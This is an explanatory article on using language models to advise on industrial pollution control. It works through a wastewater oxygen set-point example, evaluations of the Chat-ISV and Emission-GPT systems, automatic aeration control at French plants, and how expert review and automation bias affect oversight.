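# Language models as advisers in industrial pollution control: uses, expert review, accountability and assurance

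## Pollution control decisions and the language models that advise on them

Industrial pollution control is the work of keeping what a plant releases into air and water within legal limits. Plants, their consultants and the agencies that regulate them have begun to hand parts of this work to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. An advice system is software built on an LLM that gives a recommendation, a draft or an assessment to a person, who then makes the decision.

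Suppose a wastewater plant's permit limits ammonium in the discharge to 5 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Blowers push air into the treatment tanks, and the control system keeps the dissolved oxygen there at a set-point (target value) of 2.0 mg/L. An operator asks the plant's advice system how to save power, and its answer is to lower the set-point to 1.2 mg/L.

Plenty of published text supports this advice, though it may not suit this particular plant. *Escaping Historical Lock-in*, a 2025 article on redesigning treatment plants, attributes about half of a plant's energy use to its oxygen-consuming bacteria. The figure of 2.0 mg/L is also partly a convention. McCullough, Bott and Vanrolleghem (2026), in *Ammonia oxidizer adaptation to low dissolved oxygen concentrations for biological nutrient removal*, trace it to early studies that found the bacteria slowing down below 1.0 to 2.0 mg/L, after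 which design guidance settled on the upper figure. They also describe a full-scale plant where researchers ran one of eight parallel treatment lines below 0.5 mg/L and saw no loss of performance. However, the sludge from all eight lines mixed afterwards, so the bacteria kept returning to well-aerated water.

### What the operator would need to know

Bacteria remove the ammonium by oxidising it, first to nitrite and then to nitrate. This is nitrification, and it slows when oxygen runs short. Engineers usually describe the slowdown with the Monod function:

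relative rate = S / (K + S)

S is the dissolved oxygen concentration and K is the half-saturation coefficient, the oxygen level at which the bacteria work at half their maximum speed. McCullough and colleagues give typical values of K from 0.25 to more than 1.0 mg/L for the bacterial communities usually found in treatment plants. The table applies the formula to both set-points, first with an accurate oxygen sensor and then with one that reads 1 mg/L too high.

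| Sensor | Reading (mg/L) | True oxygen (mg/L) | Rate if K = 0.25 | Rate if K = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 89% | 67% |
| Accurate | 1.2 | 1.2 | 83% | 55% |
| Reads 1 mg/L too high | 2.0 | 1.0 | 80% | 50% |
| Reads 1 mg/L too high | 1.2 | 0.2 | 44% | 17% |

If the sensor is accurate, the change lowers the plant's nitrification rate by 7% to 18%, all else being equal. This would have little effect at a plant with spare capacity, but one that already comes close to 5 mg/L on cold mornings might well exceed it. The actual loss may differ because the bacterial community can adapt to low oxygen. McCullough and colleagues found that capacity held steady or rose in some studies and fell in others, and they regard the limits and durability of adaptation as open questions. That uncertainty is a reason to lower the oxygen in small steps and monitor the ammonium.

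The sensor's condition can matter more than K. Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations*, cite tests in which an optical oxygen sensor read about 1 mg/L too high after 14 days without manual cleaning, because a film of microbes had grown on it. With that error, a set-point of 1.2 mg/L leaves 0.2 mg/L in the water, and the same change cuts the rate by 44% to 67%. An electrochemical sensor read about 1 mg/L too low after a month. With that sensor, the tank would hold 2.2 mg/L, and the plant would save less power than it expected. So the operator needs to know which type of sensor is in the tank and when it was last cleaned.

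What a 5 mg/L ammonium limit requires depends on the averaging period and how ammonium is reported. Samuelsson and colleagues note that yearly or monthly averages are prevalent in Sweden, while other countries require compliance over shorter periods. A plant can meet a monthly average despite a few hours of high concentrations that could breach a daily maximum. Laboratories may report ammonium as the whole ion or only as the nitrogen in it, and 5 mg/L of the nitrogen is about 6.4 mg/L of the ion. Koester, managing director of Moonshot Missions, advises operators to read the entire permit and its factsheet, including the footnotes to the monitoring tables, which may point to further conditions elsewhere.

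The operator also has to ask what will bring the oxygen back up when a heavy load arrives. Many plants use ammonium-based aeration control. In its cascade form, one controller compares the measured ammonium with a target and calculates the oxygen set-point, and a second controller works out the airflow needed to reach it. The operator of such a plant chooses the ammonium target and perhaps an upper and lower bound for oxygen, so a recommendation to "set oxygen to 1.2" may not match any setting the operator can enter. Xylem's *Ammonium-Based Aeration Control in Wastewater*, a 2014 paper from an equipment vendor, describes a simpler rule that holds oxygen at 2.0 mg/L when ammonium is above 1.5 mg/L and at 0.5 mg/L otherwise. This rule lets oxygen go far below 1.2 mg/L, but unlike a fixed set-point of 1.2, it raises oxygen again when ammonium rises above the threshold.

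The saving to be weighed against all this is real but moderate. *Impact of Ammonia-Based Aeration Control (ABAC) on Energy Consumption* puts it at about 9% of energy costs a year for one such control system. Most of what the operator needs to know is in the permit, the maintenance log and the memory of last winter rather than in textbooks. An advice system can use this information only if somebody has typed it in or connected the system to its source.

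### From the process to the penalty

Long before the operator made any decisions about this discharge, engineers chose the production process, which determines what pollutants arise, and then the treatment equipment, often on a consultant's recommendation. Wastewater treatment uses tanks, blowers and settling basins. For air emissions, *Industrial emission controls* (Schafer, 2024) describes filters; scrubbers, which wash pollutants out of exhaust gas with a liquid; and selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The catalytic method removes 80 to 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides, but the catalyst is expensive. A wrong choice ties up capital in equipment that cannot meet the limit or meets it at needless cost.

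A permit writer at a public agency sets the limit on a plant's pollution. In the United States, a plant that discharges wastewater into a river needs a permit under the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES). *NPDES Permit Basics*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the permit as a translation of general law into provisions for each discharger. These provisions, called permit conditions, are legally binding requirements such as an emission limit or a duty to monitor. The permit generally limits how much of a pollutant may leave the plant but lets the plant choose the technology, which leaves a good deal of room for advice. The public can comment on a draft. The final permit runs for up to five years, so a limit that is too loose can harm a river for years, and one that is too strict can cost the plant money for just as long.

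The plant then samples its own discharge and sends the results to the agency, and inspectors visit to check. EPA's *Standard Conditions of NPDES Permits* (2010) lists duties that every such permit contains, including to operate and maintain the treatment equipment properly, and to report any breach that might endanger health or the environment orally within 24 hours and in writing within five days. The permit holder must comply, wherever the advice came from. Inspectors cannot follow up everything, so agencies screen cases, sorting them by whether they deserve a closer look without deciding whether anyone broke the law. A screening error either wastes an inspector's day or leaves a polluter uninvestigated.

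Penalties can be large. A breach of the US Clean Water Act can cost up to $68,445 per day for each violation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Yes Inflation Affects Everything*. *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026), in the online federal rulebook eCFR, lists maximum penalties under the Clean Air Act of up to $472,901, depending on the provision. In Britain, a court fined Anglian Water £560,000 over a 2018 incident that began with a fault in the aeration process, and the ammonium example could end in a similar fault. Local Government Lawyer's *Water company fined £560k over sewage discharge* reports that more than 3.9 million litres of sewage reached a tributary of the River Wid and killed fish and invertebrates along three kilometres. A plant's own monitoring data can also lead to a conviction. *Landmark case sees Dŵr Cymru Welsh Water fined £1.35m*,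 from the regulator Natural Resources Wales, describes over 800 permit breaches found in the company's self-monitoring data for 2020 and 2021. People managed all of these incidents without LLM advice, which was not yet available.

### How an advice system arrives at an answer

An LLM by itself draws on patterns in its training text, which will rarely include one plant's permit or last week's readings. Retrieval supplies the missing information. A developer collects documents such as the permit, equipment manuals, regulations and old incident reports. Software splits them into passages and, in the usual design, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the operator types a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt. The LLM then writes an answer that cites the passages. The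 operator can open the cited passages, but they may not support the sentences that cite them. Splitting documents can also separate related text. If a table of limits ends up in one passage and its footnotes in another, the search may retrieve only the table.

Some systems add a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named things and the links between them. One link might connect a tank to its outfall, another the outfall to its ammonium limit, and a third the limit to the months when it applies. Software can follow these links from the tank to the right limit without relying on a search to find the right paragraph. LLMs can help build the graph. *Large language models in aquatic risk assessment* (Li, Cheng and You, 2026) describes the two main steps as picking out the entities in a text (a pollutant, a place, a concentration) and then the relations between them. It cites a project that drew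 17,780 records from 7,166 documents in a single pass. In another, on materials chemistry, a fine-tuned LLM achieved accuracy and recall above 80%. That is useful, but with recall just above 80%, almost one item in five is missing from the graph.

An agent is an LLM connected to tools and allowed to work in several steps. It can query a database or run a process simulation, then use the result to choose its next action. An agent asked about the oxygen set-point could fetch last winter's ammonium readings before answering. Chen, Li and colleagues (January 2026) found in *Leveraging LLMs for Environmental Complexity* that fine-tuning on environmental textbook knowledge raised precision on standardised tasks by 1% and response efficiency by 52%, but lowered performance inside agent workflows by 3%. The best general models did about 10% better on decisions that cut across disciplines. Most of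 these differences are small, and newer general models have come out since.

Tests of such systems produce thousands of free-text answers, more than experts can mark, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a rubric. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*, used five judges in a study from September 2026: DeepSeek-v4-pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M3, Kimi-k2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each score, they dropped the highest and lowest marks and averaged the remaining three. This protects the result against one outlying mark, but not against an error that all five judges share. On a task of proposing research hypotheses, their small specialised model BioWater scored 13.01, compared with 12.19 for Ministral-3:8b, the model they built it from.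 The practical value of this difference to an operator is hard to judge because the tasks came from research abstracts, not a running plant.

Plants already use other software that can look similar to an advice system. A numerical prediction model uses data to predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's air quality or tonight's ammonium load. An automatic controller continuously takes measurements, compares them with a target and adjusts the airflow without human approval. An advice system produces text, and nothing in the tank changes until a person acts on it. Xu and colleagues argue that engineers now have to coordinate many separate models and translate their outputs into decisions, and that LLMs could take over some of this work. The advice would then also carry any errors made by the underlying models.

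### How the advice can go wrong

The best-known failure is the invented fact, or hallucination, which Li and colleagues count among the main obstacles to using LLMs in environmental science. The advice system might support its figure of 1.2 mg/L with a manufacturer's trial that never took place. With retrieval, the operator can easily check this by looking for the trial in the cited document. An omission is harder to spot. If the answer leaves out that the ammonium limit tightens in November, every sentence in it may still be true, and a reviewer who reads only the answer will find nothing to correct.

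The system may also apply a valid rule to a plant it doesn't suit. An oxygen level of 1.2 mg/L could be excellent for a warm plant that keeps its sludge for a long time but poor for a cold plant that does not. Or the system may give a genuine limit that applies to a different outfall.

A missed contradiction occurs when the system has the evidence of a problem but fails to connect it. For example, the airflow may have been falling for two weeks while the incoming load has not changed, the oxygen reading has stayed at exactly 2.0 and the ammonium has been rising slowly. An experienced operator would suspect the oxygen sensor, because if it increasingly overstates the oxygen level, the controller will keep cutting the air to hold the reading at 2.0. A different failure occurs if the system has only the oxygen reading. Its reasoning is then sound but relies on a faulty sensor, and the plant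 still discharges water over the limit. Even an expert cannot find this error by reading the advice.

Evaluators need to count severe errors separately from incomplete answers. A severe error is an output that is factually wrong in a way that could mislead a decision. The distinction is useful for scoring, but an incomplete answer can still lead an operator to breach a winter limit that it left out.

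### Who checks the output

Expert review means that a qualified person examines a system's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. In the strictest form, that person approves every output. This takes little work at a plant that changes its oxygen set-point a few times a month, and the engineer has time to check the sensor log. At an agency that produces hundreds of drafts a week, reviewers may start to skim. Skimming makes them more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

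Checking a sample takes less work and yields an estimate of the error rate, but the other outputs take effect unread. Small samples also provide little information about rare errors. If 2% of outputs contain a severe error, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 64% chance of coming across at least one.

In the lightest form of oversight, a person steps in only when an alarm goes off, which is how operators already supervise automatic controllers. This arrangement depends on what triggers the alarm. A low-oxygen alarm set at 0.8 mg/L will not go off if the fouled sensor reads 1.2 mg/L while the water holds 0.2. An ammonium sensor at the outlet would detect the resulting rise in ammonium, but Xylem warns that by the time such a sensor detects a peak, it may be too late to correct it. Lowering a clean hand-held oxygen meter into the tank before anyone changes the set-point would show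 within a few minutes whether the fixed sensor is wrong.

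## Chat-ISV: advice on controlling organic vapours in steelmaking

Volatile organic compounds (VOCs) are carbon-based chemicals that evaporate easily, such as benzene. *Analysis of the synergistic benefits of typical technologies for pollution reduction* estimates that the iron and steel industry in Beijing, Tianjin and the neighbouring province of Hebei released 235,400 tonnes of them in 2015. To cut these emissions, an engineer must know which compounds a process gives off, where they escape and what equipment would remove them. The evidence is scattered across hundreds of research papers. *Traceable Knowledge Graph Reasoning Enables LLM-Assisted Decision Support for Industrial VOCs* (Su, Ding and colleagues, May 2026) describes Chat-ISV, an advice system that answers such questions from those papers.

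### Why the vapours are hard to control

Sintering heats iron ore dust, limestone and coke or coal as fuel until they fuse into lumps that a blast furnace can use. In the laboratory tests reported in *The ignored emission of volatile organic compounds from iron ore sinter process* (2019), the mixture emitted VOCs and nitric oxide between 3 and 24 minutes after ignition, and sulphur dioxide from minute 15. The VOC concentration peaked at 34.5 parts per million when coal was the only fuel.

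Sinter plant exhaust contains very little organic vapour. Su and colleagues quote an emission factor (the mass of pollutant released per unit of production) of 11.14 grams of non-methane hydrocarbons per tonne of sinter. The Stockholm Convention's *Annex 16 Complementary information to source category 2a Iron Ore Sintering* assumes 2,000 cubic metres of exhaust gas per tonne in one of its calculations. On those figures, each cubic metre holds about 5.6 milligrams. Burning the vapours supplies far less heat than the process needs. Warming 2,000 cubic metres of gas by 100°C takes about 260 megajoules, and 11 grams of hydrocarbon release about half a megajoule when they burn, so the plant has to recover heat or buy fuel to make up the difference. Catalysts and adsorbents work at lower temperatures, but dust and sulphur dioxide in the exhaust can foul them.

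A plant can also control what goes into the process. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) required US sinter plants to keep either the oil content of the raw material at or below 0.02% or VOC emissions at or below 0.2 pounds per ton of sinter, both as 30-day averages. The VOC limit is about 100 grams per tonne, roughly nine times the emission factor above.

Coking bakes coal into coke in a battery, a row of ovens with shared walls. Gas leaks from the ovens' doors, lids and offtakes (the pipes that carry gas away), and no single chimney collects it. EPA's *Final Amendments to Air Toxics Standards for Coke Ovens* (2024) therefore included benzene monitors at the plant's boundary and required plants to find and correct the cause if readings passed a set level. The rule also replaced an equation for estimating door leaks that was based only on data from 1981. Gas that goes up a flue can still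 pass through a filter. *Composition, characteristics, and treatment technologies of condensable particulate matter* describes substances that are gases in the flue but turn into liquid or solid particles within seconds of leaving it.

Advice that suits a coke oven door may be useless for a sinter exhaust, so an advice system has to keep track of which controls suit which processes and compounds.

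### From 382 papers to an answer

Su and colleagues collected 382 papers from 1996 to 2025, downloading each by hand. The searches they list returned only 346 papers, including 169 on coking and 46 on sintering. Software then split the papers into overlapping passages of at most 2,000 characters.

An LLM read each passage and recorded the items it mentioned and the relations between them. Each item had to fit one of nine types, such as a process, compound, control technology or regulation, and each relation one of twelve, such as "emits", "controlled by" or "measured by". Given a sentence reporting chloromethane in sinter exhaust, the LLM would create nodes for sintering and chloromethane and join them with an "emits" link. It also had to supply the supporting text and a confidence score. Software then repaired malformed records and merged different names for the same item, such as "RTO"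 and "regenerative thermal oxidizer", a device that burns vapours and reuses the heat. The finished knowledge graph has 27,180 nodes and 81,779 links.

When a user asks a question, Chat-ISV searches the graph first. An LLM translates the question into a database query, which might lead from coking to the compounds it emits and then to their controls. The software then finds the passages that mention the matching nodes and adds them to the prompt. If the graph yields too little, the software searches the passages by meaning, as in ordinary retrieval. It uses Wikipedia only as a last resort, and the system should then answer conservatively and mark any claims about the industry that it could not support.

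Users can see the relevant part of the graph and trace an answer to its source passages. This is useful because a measurement from a sinter plant deserves more trust than a general sentence from an encyclopaedia. The methods section does not give the name or version of the model that writes the answers, only the label "base large language model", so readers cannot compare the scores with those of a known model.

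### What the fall in isolated nodes means

A search that follows links cannot reach an isolated node, which has no links. In the first version of the graph, 57% of the nodes were isolated. Su and colleagues first changed the prompt to let the LLM link two things that appeared in the same sentence or paragraph, which left 49.88% of nodes isolated (36,397 of 72,967). They then made every passage a node, with a "mentions" link to each thing named in it, and cleaned up the rest of the graph. The isolated share fell to 4.08% (1,109 of 27,180).

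Much of this fall comes from reorganising the database. Before the second step, 45,662 of the nodes were single observations, mostly numbers. The researchers turned most of them into properties of other nodes, merged duplicates and deleted redundant isolated nodes. A node also stops counting as isolated once it is linked to its own source passage, even if no paper relates it to anything else. These "mentions" links make up 54,255 of the final 81,779 links, or about two-thirds.

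The number of named relations, such as "emits" and "controlled by", fell from 26,052 to 25,155 in the second step, not counting links to single measurements and a mixed group that includes co-occurrence links. The graph is easier to search because these relations connect fewer duplicates. Only 2,582 links, about 3% of all links, connect something to a control technology, and these matter most for advice. Their number rose from 1,440 after the researchers let a model infer some of them.

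A link based on words occurring together is weaker evidence than a relation stated in the text. If a passage says that activated carbon captured benzene but not chloromethane, co-occurrence links activated carbon to both compounds in the same way. If an introduction lists ten pollutants and five technologies without saying which technology removes which pollutant, co-occurrence gives fifty possible pairs, none of which the text supports. Su and colleagues accept a slight loss of precision in the relations in return for better retrieval and traceability. This is reasonable if the user follows the link to the passage and reads it, but not if the LLM treats the link itself as a finding.

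Counting mentions is a similarly weak guide to choosing a treatment method. Catalytic treatment accounts for 45% of the mentions of VOC treatment technologies in the papers, and thermal combustion for 13%. These shares measure what researchers write about, not which method works on dilute, dusty gas at an acceptable cost.

### Reading the expert scores

Four experts each scored Chat-ISV's answers to 100 questions, for a total of 400 ratings. An answer received 2 points if it was correct, coherent, traceable and useful. It received 1 point if it was largely correct but lacked depth, missed key details or strayed slightly from the context, and 0 if it contained a clear factual error, invented data or a major fault in logic. Su and colleagues call the procedure double-blind, but blinding normally hides which system wrote an answer, and all the rated answers came from Chat-ISV.

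In a wider test, the researchers replaced the steel papers with more than 4,000 segmented Wikipedia documents on subjects such as water treatment and marine pollution. The same four-expert procedure produced another 400 ratings.

| | Steel questions | Wider test |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (2 points) | 284 (71.0%) | 241 (60.3%) |
| Incomplete (1 point) | 107 (26.8%) | 137 (34.3%) |
| Severe error (0 points) | 9 (2.25%) | 22 (5.5%) |
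| Precision, from the counts | 96.9% | 91.6% |
| Recall, from the counts | 72.6% | 63.8% |

The headline result for the steel questions is a precision of 96.93%. Su and colleagues calculate it by treating fully correct ratings as true positives, severe errors as false positives and incomplete answers as false negatives:

precision = fully correct / (fully correct + severe errors) = 284 / (284 + 9) = 96.9%

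recall = fully correct / (fully correct + incomplete) = 284 / (284 + 107) = 72.6%

The precision figure leaves out the 107 incomplete ratings, so a system with one fully correct rating, 399 incomplete ones and no severe errors would score 100%. In an ordinary search test, precision is the share of relevant results among everything the user receives, and users of Chat-ISV receive the incomplete answers too. The experts gave full marks in 71% of ratings, so the 96.9% precision doesn't mean that almost all the answers were right. The average score of 1.69 out of 2 includes all three groups, but it doesn't show how many answers were wrong.

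For the wider test, the paper reports a precision of 91.79% and a recall of 65.08%, slightly above what its own counts give. More importantly, severe errors were more than twice as common as in the steel test, so the steel test's rate of 2.25% cannot be assumed to apply to another subject or set of documents.

Even for steel, 2.25% is a share of ratings, and an engineer is more likely to care about the share of questions. All nine zeros came from Experts B and D, who each rated every question once, so the zeros fell on between five and nine different questions. At least one expert therefore found a severe error in 5% to 9% of the answers. A hundred questions is also a small sample for establishing a low error rate, as the section on independent checks discusses.

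Su and colleagues take the fact that A and C gave no zeros as further evidence that the graph prevents fabrication. But all four experts rated the same answers, and A and C judged every answer that B or D marked as a severe error to be at least largely correct. Either B and D were too strict or A and C missed something, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

The correlations between pairs of experts ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, so they tended to rank the answers in a similar order, though far from identically. Correlation is a poor measure of where each expert set the boundary between incomplete and wrong, because two experts' scores would correlate perfectly even if one always marked a point lower than the other. The highest correlation was between B, who gave zeros, and C, who gave none.

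One published example shows how unclear the distinction between 0 and 1 point was. When asked for the average emission factor for non-methane hydrocarbons from sintering, Chat-ISV replied that its sources did not state it completely. Experts A and C gave this 1 point and B gave it 0. Chat-ISV failed to find the figure, but its reply probably would not have misled anyone, so at least one zero may not be a severe error. The test also asked whether sintering produces VOCs at all. Chat-ISV said yes and received 2 points from each of the three experts whose scores the paper prints. Easy questions like this raise the average without showing much about the advice an engineer would need.

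### When an omission is as dangerous as an error

Some omissions hardly matter. If an answer lists eight similar hydrocarbons but leaves out a ninth that the same equipment would remove, the engineer still buys the right equipment. But an omission is as dangerous as a false statement when the missing fact would have changed the decision and the engineer cannot tell from the answer that anything is missing.

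An answer that left out the chlorinated compounds in sinter exhaust, for example, could lead a plant to buy the wrong equipment, yet under the rubric it might well receive 1 point. An engineer who reads only about ordinary hydrocarbons might choose to burn the vapours. Burning chlorinated compounds produces hydrogen chloride, which corrodes equipment, and dioxins can form as the gas cools. *Influence of iron ore properties on dioxin emissions during iron ore sintering* attributes more than half of the dioxins from iron and steelmaking to sintering, and cites estimates that the human body takes 7 to 11 years to clear half of what it has absorbed.

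Su and colleagues report that Chat-ISV lost most of its recall on questions about rare items that required several links, because the software favoured nearby, high-confidence parts of the graph. They consider this caution suitable for industrial safety, where factual correctness comes first. It is suitable if the engineer uses the answer as a starting point for reading, but much less so if the engineer takes it for a complete list, since non-specialists are least likely to notice when rare compounds are missing.

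The scores do not distinguish harmless omissions from dangerous ones. The share of ratings with a dangerous fault could be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the 107 incomplete ratings concerned a fact that would have changed a decision, to about 29%, if all of them did. Evaluators could narrow this range by asking the experts whether a competent engineer would have decided differently with the fact missing from each incomplete answer.

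### The comparison with general models

Su and colleagues also compared Chat-ISV with general-purpose models but report no expert ratings for them. They print excerpts from eight models' answers to one sample question, about the main VOCs from sintering. Most of these models were old by May 2026. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, came out in mid-2024. The general-purpose models also answered without access to the 382 papers. A fairer test would give a current model the same papers through ordinary retrieval, which would show whether the graph adds anything.

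The sample answers do not clearly favour Chat-ISV either. Su and colleagues criticise Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2.5 for overlooking evidence of unusually high concentrations of chlorinated compounds, though both models named several such compounds. The paper's graph associates sintering most strongly with polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, several of which are carcinogens. Five of the eight general models named this group, while the excerpt from Chat-ISV's answer mentions only "aromatics".

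Chat-ISV did supply numbers that the others lacked, including the 11.14 grams per tonne that it had failed to find in the expert test. It also gave 0.9973 grams of chloromethane per tonne of sinter, but elsewhere in the paper the same number appears in milligrams per cubic metre. At 2,000 cubic metres of gas per tonne, that concentration would equal about 2 grams per tonne, twice as much. The error could have come from the system or the write-up, and an engineer would have to check the original study to find out which unit is right.

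No plant acted on any of this advice. The questions were about the research literature, and the plan to connect the system to live monitoring data has not yet been carried out. The experts' scoring was a test of the system rather than expert review, because no decision depended on it. Anyone can ask Chat-ISV questions on its public web page, but users have to check its answers themselves.

### How Emission-GPT was scored

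*Emission-GPT* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) describes an earlier system whose scoring method can be compared with Chat-ISV's. It covers air emissions in general, with 10,332 documents and no knowledge graph. The system retrieves passages, and Alibaba's Qwen-plus model writes the answer. It can also query emission databases and recommend emission factors, which the developers demonstrated for vehicle exhausts. It puts values from official guidelines first and ranks the others on a four-point scale, with weights of 35% for how well the data represent the case, 35% for the method, 20% for the sample and 10% for the authority of the source.

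Eight experts with doctorates scored the answers that Emission-GPT, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 gave to 15 questions. They rated each answer from 0 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, specification (technical language and depth), citation and authority, and overall impression. Emission-GPT averaged 4.69 for relevance, 4.66 for citation, 4.46 for specification, 4.37 for accuracy and 4.19 for overall impression. It scored best or tied for best on all five. On citation, it won 14 of its 15 comparisons with DeepSeek R1 and tied the other. The three systems performed about equally on the easiest questions.

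The Emission-GPT study improves on the Chat-ISV study by having experts score the rival models. But both rivals are now well out of date, and there is no mention of blinding in the description of the evaluation. Some of Emission-GPT's references are file names ending in ".md", so an expert could have guessed which system wrote the answer. The citation score also favours a system with a document library to cite.

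An average on a five-point scale can hide severe errors. Eight experts rating the answers to 15 questions produce 120 accuracy ratings. An average of 4.37 could mean that most answers had a small flaw, or that 105 ratings were perfect and 15 were zero. This difference matters to anyone relying on the advice, and the three-way count used for Chat-ISV would show it.

Despite the high marks for citation, some of Emission-GPT's published answers have faulty references. In a sample answer on ammonia, it gave a Dutch emission figure for 2015 and cited an article from 2009. In another, on black carbon, it printed symbols such as "EF_BC1" instead of emission factors, with a reference attached to each range. A reviewer could catch the impossible date by checking the reference list, but would have to open the sources to discover that a plausible number was missing from them. Ye and colleagues also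 ran an automatic test of retrieval, in which about 15% to 100% of the retrieved passages were relevant, depending on the type and difficulty of the question. They attribute the low values partly to the scoring software's trouble with mixed Chinese and English text.

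## Wastewater plants: advice to operators and automatic control

A wastewater plant can give an advice system more information than the research papers behind Chat-ISV, because its sensors take readings every few minutes and a new set-point changes the treatment within hours. Researchers have measured the effects of automatic control software at some of these plants, but there is still little published evidence on using LLMs there.

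### What operators adjust

Operators mainly adjust air, chemicals and sludge. Bacteria need air to turn ammonium into nitrate (nitrification), so too little air leaves ammonium in the discharge. Too much air leaves nitrate, because a second group of bacteria turns nitrate into nitrogen gas only where oxygen is scarce.

Plants use chlorine compounds to kill bacteria, iron salts to remove phosphorus and polymers to help squeeze water out of the sludge. Here too, operators tend to use more than they need. According to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days, so operators in Wilmington, Delaware, long kept the disinfectant dose high to be safe. Sludge consists largely of the bacteria that treat the water. Operators pump some of it back from the settling tanks and remove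 the rest. If they remove too much, the plant loses slow-growing nitrifying bacteria faster than they can multiply.

Wasted air costs a little electricity, whereas a breach of the permit can cost a fine. Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *Green AI in Industry*, express this imbalance as a formula. The operator has to choose an amount of air before knowing how much the bacteria will need. Electricity costs p per unit of air. Each unit too many carries a further cost φ, and each unit too few carries a larger cost ψ. The expected cost is lowest when

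probability that the air is enough = (ψ − p) / (φ + ψ)

Suppose p and φ are both 1 and ψ is 20. The operator should then supply enough air to meet the need 19 times out of 21, or about 90% of the time. If the need is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, that takes 113 units. A better forecast that halves the standard deviation lowers this to 107 units, with the same 10% risk of falling short. But an operator who cut the air to 107 units without the better forecast would fall short about a quarter of the time. Similarly, advice to lower an oxygen set-point saves energy safely only if it is based on better information about what the plant needs, or if the plant was supplying more air than even a cautious operator would choose.

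### Automatic control at French plants

Abitbol and colleagues wrote their study for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. It covers 164 French wastewater plants run by Veolia, a large water, waste and energy company, from January 2022 to July 2025. By the end of that period, software from the start-up Purecontrol had taken over control of the aeration at 139 of them.

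This software combines at least four numerical models and is not an LLM. The models, which range from linear regression to neural networks, estimate the incoming pollution, the dry-weather flow, the effect of rain and the power each piece of equipment uses. The software uses these estimates to work out when and how strongly to aerate in order to meet the discharge limits at the lowest electricity cost, and it sends the set-points to the plant's existing automation. The plant's managers authorise the software as a whole and do not approve each set-point.

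Veolia introduced the software in stages, so the researchers could compare the change in each plant's electricity use after the software took over with the change over the same weeks at plants that had not yet switched. The table gives the average effects over the first ten weeks.

| | Software in control all day | Days with some software control | Software installed, on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
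| Electricity use | −5.4% | −3.5% | −3.0% |
| Carbon dioxide from electricity | −6.0% | −4.0% | −3.3% |
| Electricity cost | −8.2% | −5.5% | −4.6% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 5.4% saving runs from 2.1% to 8.7%. Installing the software saved less than this on average because it was off 42% of the time afterwards. Costs fell by more than electricity use because the software made most of its cuts during hours when power is expensive. The plants that had used the least electricity per unit of water beforehand showed no significant saving.

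In hand-collected samples of the discharge, ammonium fell by 0.29 mg/L from an average of 1.73 mg/L, and nitrate fell by 0.51 mg/L from an average of 1.97 mg/L. Phosphate did not change significantly. The odds of meeting the ammonium limit rose by about 79%, so a plant that used to pass 95% of its tests would pass about 97%.

These water-quality figures may overstate the software's benefit. Plant managers had withdrawn permission in 46% of the hours when it was off, Purecontrol's staff had taken over manually in another 24%, and only the remaining 30% were connection failures. If people tend to switch the software off when treatment is going badly, water quality will look better than it should in the hours when it is on. It is therefore safer to conclude that the software made the discharge no worse than that it improved it. Abitbol and colleagues checked their electricity result by dropping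 the weeks with many deliberate interruptions, and the saving fell only slightly, to 4.4%. The data came from the two companies, although economists outside them did the analysis.

The arrangement has several safeguards. Purecontrol first spends two to three months calibrating its models on the plant's own data. Managers can withdraw permission at any time. If the connection fails, control returns to the on-site automation and its fixed thresholds. Plants must also test ammonium and nitrate at least every ten days, and a long gap in testing can interrupt the software's control. These tests don't depend on the oxygen sensor, so they can reveal a fault in it. However, a plant could breach a daily limit several times between tests.

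The study also looked for signs that staff had become less attentive or less skilled. When the software was installed but off, plants used 2.8% more electricity than before they had it. Allowing for deliberate interruptions reduced the difference to 1.5%, which was no longer statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of lost skill.

### Recommendations that operators can decline

Some American plants use similar numerical models but leave the decision to the operator. The Wastewater Digest article, by two engineers at the consultancy Jacobs, describes models that learn from a plant's records and send recommended doses and blower settings to operators' phones. In Wilmington the messages arrive eight times a day, in time for the operators' rounds. The operator accepts or declines each recommendation, and the system records the choice.

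The reported savings are large. A plant in Pima County, Arizona, cut its disinfection chemicals by 49% and its blower power by 10% to 20%. One in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, used 15% less ferric chloride to remove phosphorus, although its operators at first followed only about 40% of the recommendations. These figures all come from the engineers' own company. The article mentions no comparison group, so part of the saving could come from the extra attention any new project brings.

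The engineers treat the acceptance rate as a measure of trust. In Pima County, operators followed nearly all the chlorine recommendations and 90% of those for the blowers. This could mean the advice was good or that they had stopped checking it (automation bias). It would be more useful to record how often operators declined a recommendation and turned out to be right.

### Talk to My Plant

Veolia is also building an LLM system, Talk to My Plant. It runs on models from the French developer Mistral AI, under an alliance the two companies announced in February 2025. According to Veolia's own account, which Stock gives in *The Intelligent Ecosystem*, operators, engineers and contract managers can ask about a plant in ordinary language and receive answers and recommendations in real time. Technicians can also use it to look up technical data.

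Stock gives no sample questions, but an operator might ask why the ammonium in one tank has risen since yesterday, or what the manual says about an alarm. The answers draw on what Stock calls Veolia's operational data and expertise. The article does not list the sources, so it is unclear whether the system can read a plant's permit or maintenance log.

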